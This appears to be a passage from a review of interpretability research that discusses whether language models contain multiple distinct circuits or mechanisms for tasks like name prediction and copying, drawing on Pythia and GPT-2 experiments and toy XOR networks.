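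The overlap between circuits also depends on how faithfulness is tested. "Accurate" here means only that a circuit gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Using another method, Edge Pruning, the researchers compared this kind of objective with one based on matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between runs was 6.4 percent with the first objective and 34 percent with the second, so the closer match made the circuits more alike, but they still differed considerably. In Pythia-160M, the alternative circuits were also less faithful, with an average accuracy of about 80 percent.

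The paper's theorem can't show that alternative circuits exist for large test sets, because its counting argument needs more candidate circuits than distinguishable outputs. A model with GPT-2 small's shape has 156 removable parts by the proof's count, so it has fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. Each test prompt at least doubles the proof's upper limit on the number of distinguishable outputs. With 156 or more prompts, that limit is at least 2¹⁵⁶, so the condition can't be met. Evidence for alternatives on test sets this large has to come from the experiments.

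### When different circuits count as one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares the author Jingcheng Niu with the previous paper, interprets differences between circuits in almost the opposite way. In its copying task, the model receives five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6 percent on average. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5 percent, so most of the variation appeared even when the frequency band stayed the same.

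The case for a single mechanism rests on four results:

- Adding the connections found in only one condition's circuit to a core shared by all five improved performance on the other conditions by 81 to 97 percent as much as on its own.
- In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the gap between that core and the full circuits.
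- In the same models, copying the internal state at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another made the output follow the source at least 94 percent of the time.
- The same procedure did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

In the last experiment, a single token at the start of the prompt signalled whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs there did the reverse. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21 percent, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

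This is good evidence that the model doesn't have a separate copying mechanism for rare words. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't have two mechanisms that produce the same answers. The two rules in the control require different answers to otherwise identical prompts, so we would expect a circuit for one rule to fail on the other. A closer control would use a network known to have two mechanisms that produce the same answer.

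The transfer results have a similar limitation. All 85 perfect circuits in the main-text XOR network give the same output for every input, so each would work wherever the others do, whether or not they use the same intermediate steps. The state-copying test does use the model's internal states, but its scores were highest in late layers, such as the 21st of 24 in the largest model. By then the model may already have computed the next word, whatever intermediate steps it used.

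The paper recognises part of this problem. It distinguishes between several small circuits that describe one computation and a model that contains several working pathways, and says that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could provide specific evidence of several pathways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that its alternatives are already active in normal operation. But it runs each circuit with everything else set to zero, which shows that the circuit is sufficient by itself, not that it produces the behaviour in the intact model.

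### Whether the tiny networks are a guide

The XOR results may not carry over to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* points out that the earlier study used simple models and tasks, and that its circuits consist of single neurons and weights, while those in language models connect whole heads and layers. A language task also has many more inputs than the four in a Boolean task, and each input can rule out a circuit. Networks trained on several gates had fewer explanations per gate, and a language model learns far more tasks at once.

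A task with more inputs need not have fewer circuits that match the network, because the number of candidates can grow by much more than the extra inputs rule out. If each candidate had an even chance of matching the network on each input, then with 10,647 candidates and four inputs, about 665 would match on every input. With 2³²⁵⁰⁰ candidates and 1,000 inputs, about 2³¹⁵⁰⁰ would. These figures illustrate the point but aren't estimates, because real circuits don't match by chance.

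Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not affect large models, but argue that anyone who believes this must explain why it would disappear. Later experiments strengthen their position on circuits. Even *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which denies that different circuits imply different mechanisms, presents its results as evidence that non-identifiability persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

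This evidence mostly concerns the first of the four questions, whether the circuit is unique. The three studies of language models compare groups of neurons or sets of connections. They don't list rival algorithms for a task or count the ways to interpret one circuit, so they have no counterpart to the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network or the coexistence of Alice's and Bob's formulas. Even if language models have many circuits, those circuits might all carry out the same algorithm. To test that, researchers would have to take two accurate circuits with little overlap, specify the intermediate variables of at least two algorithms, and intervene on those variables in both circuits.
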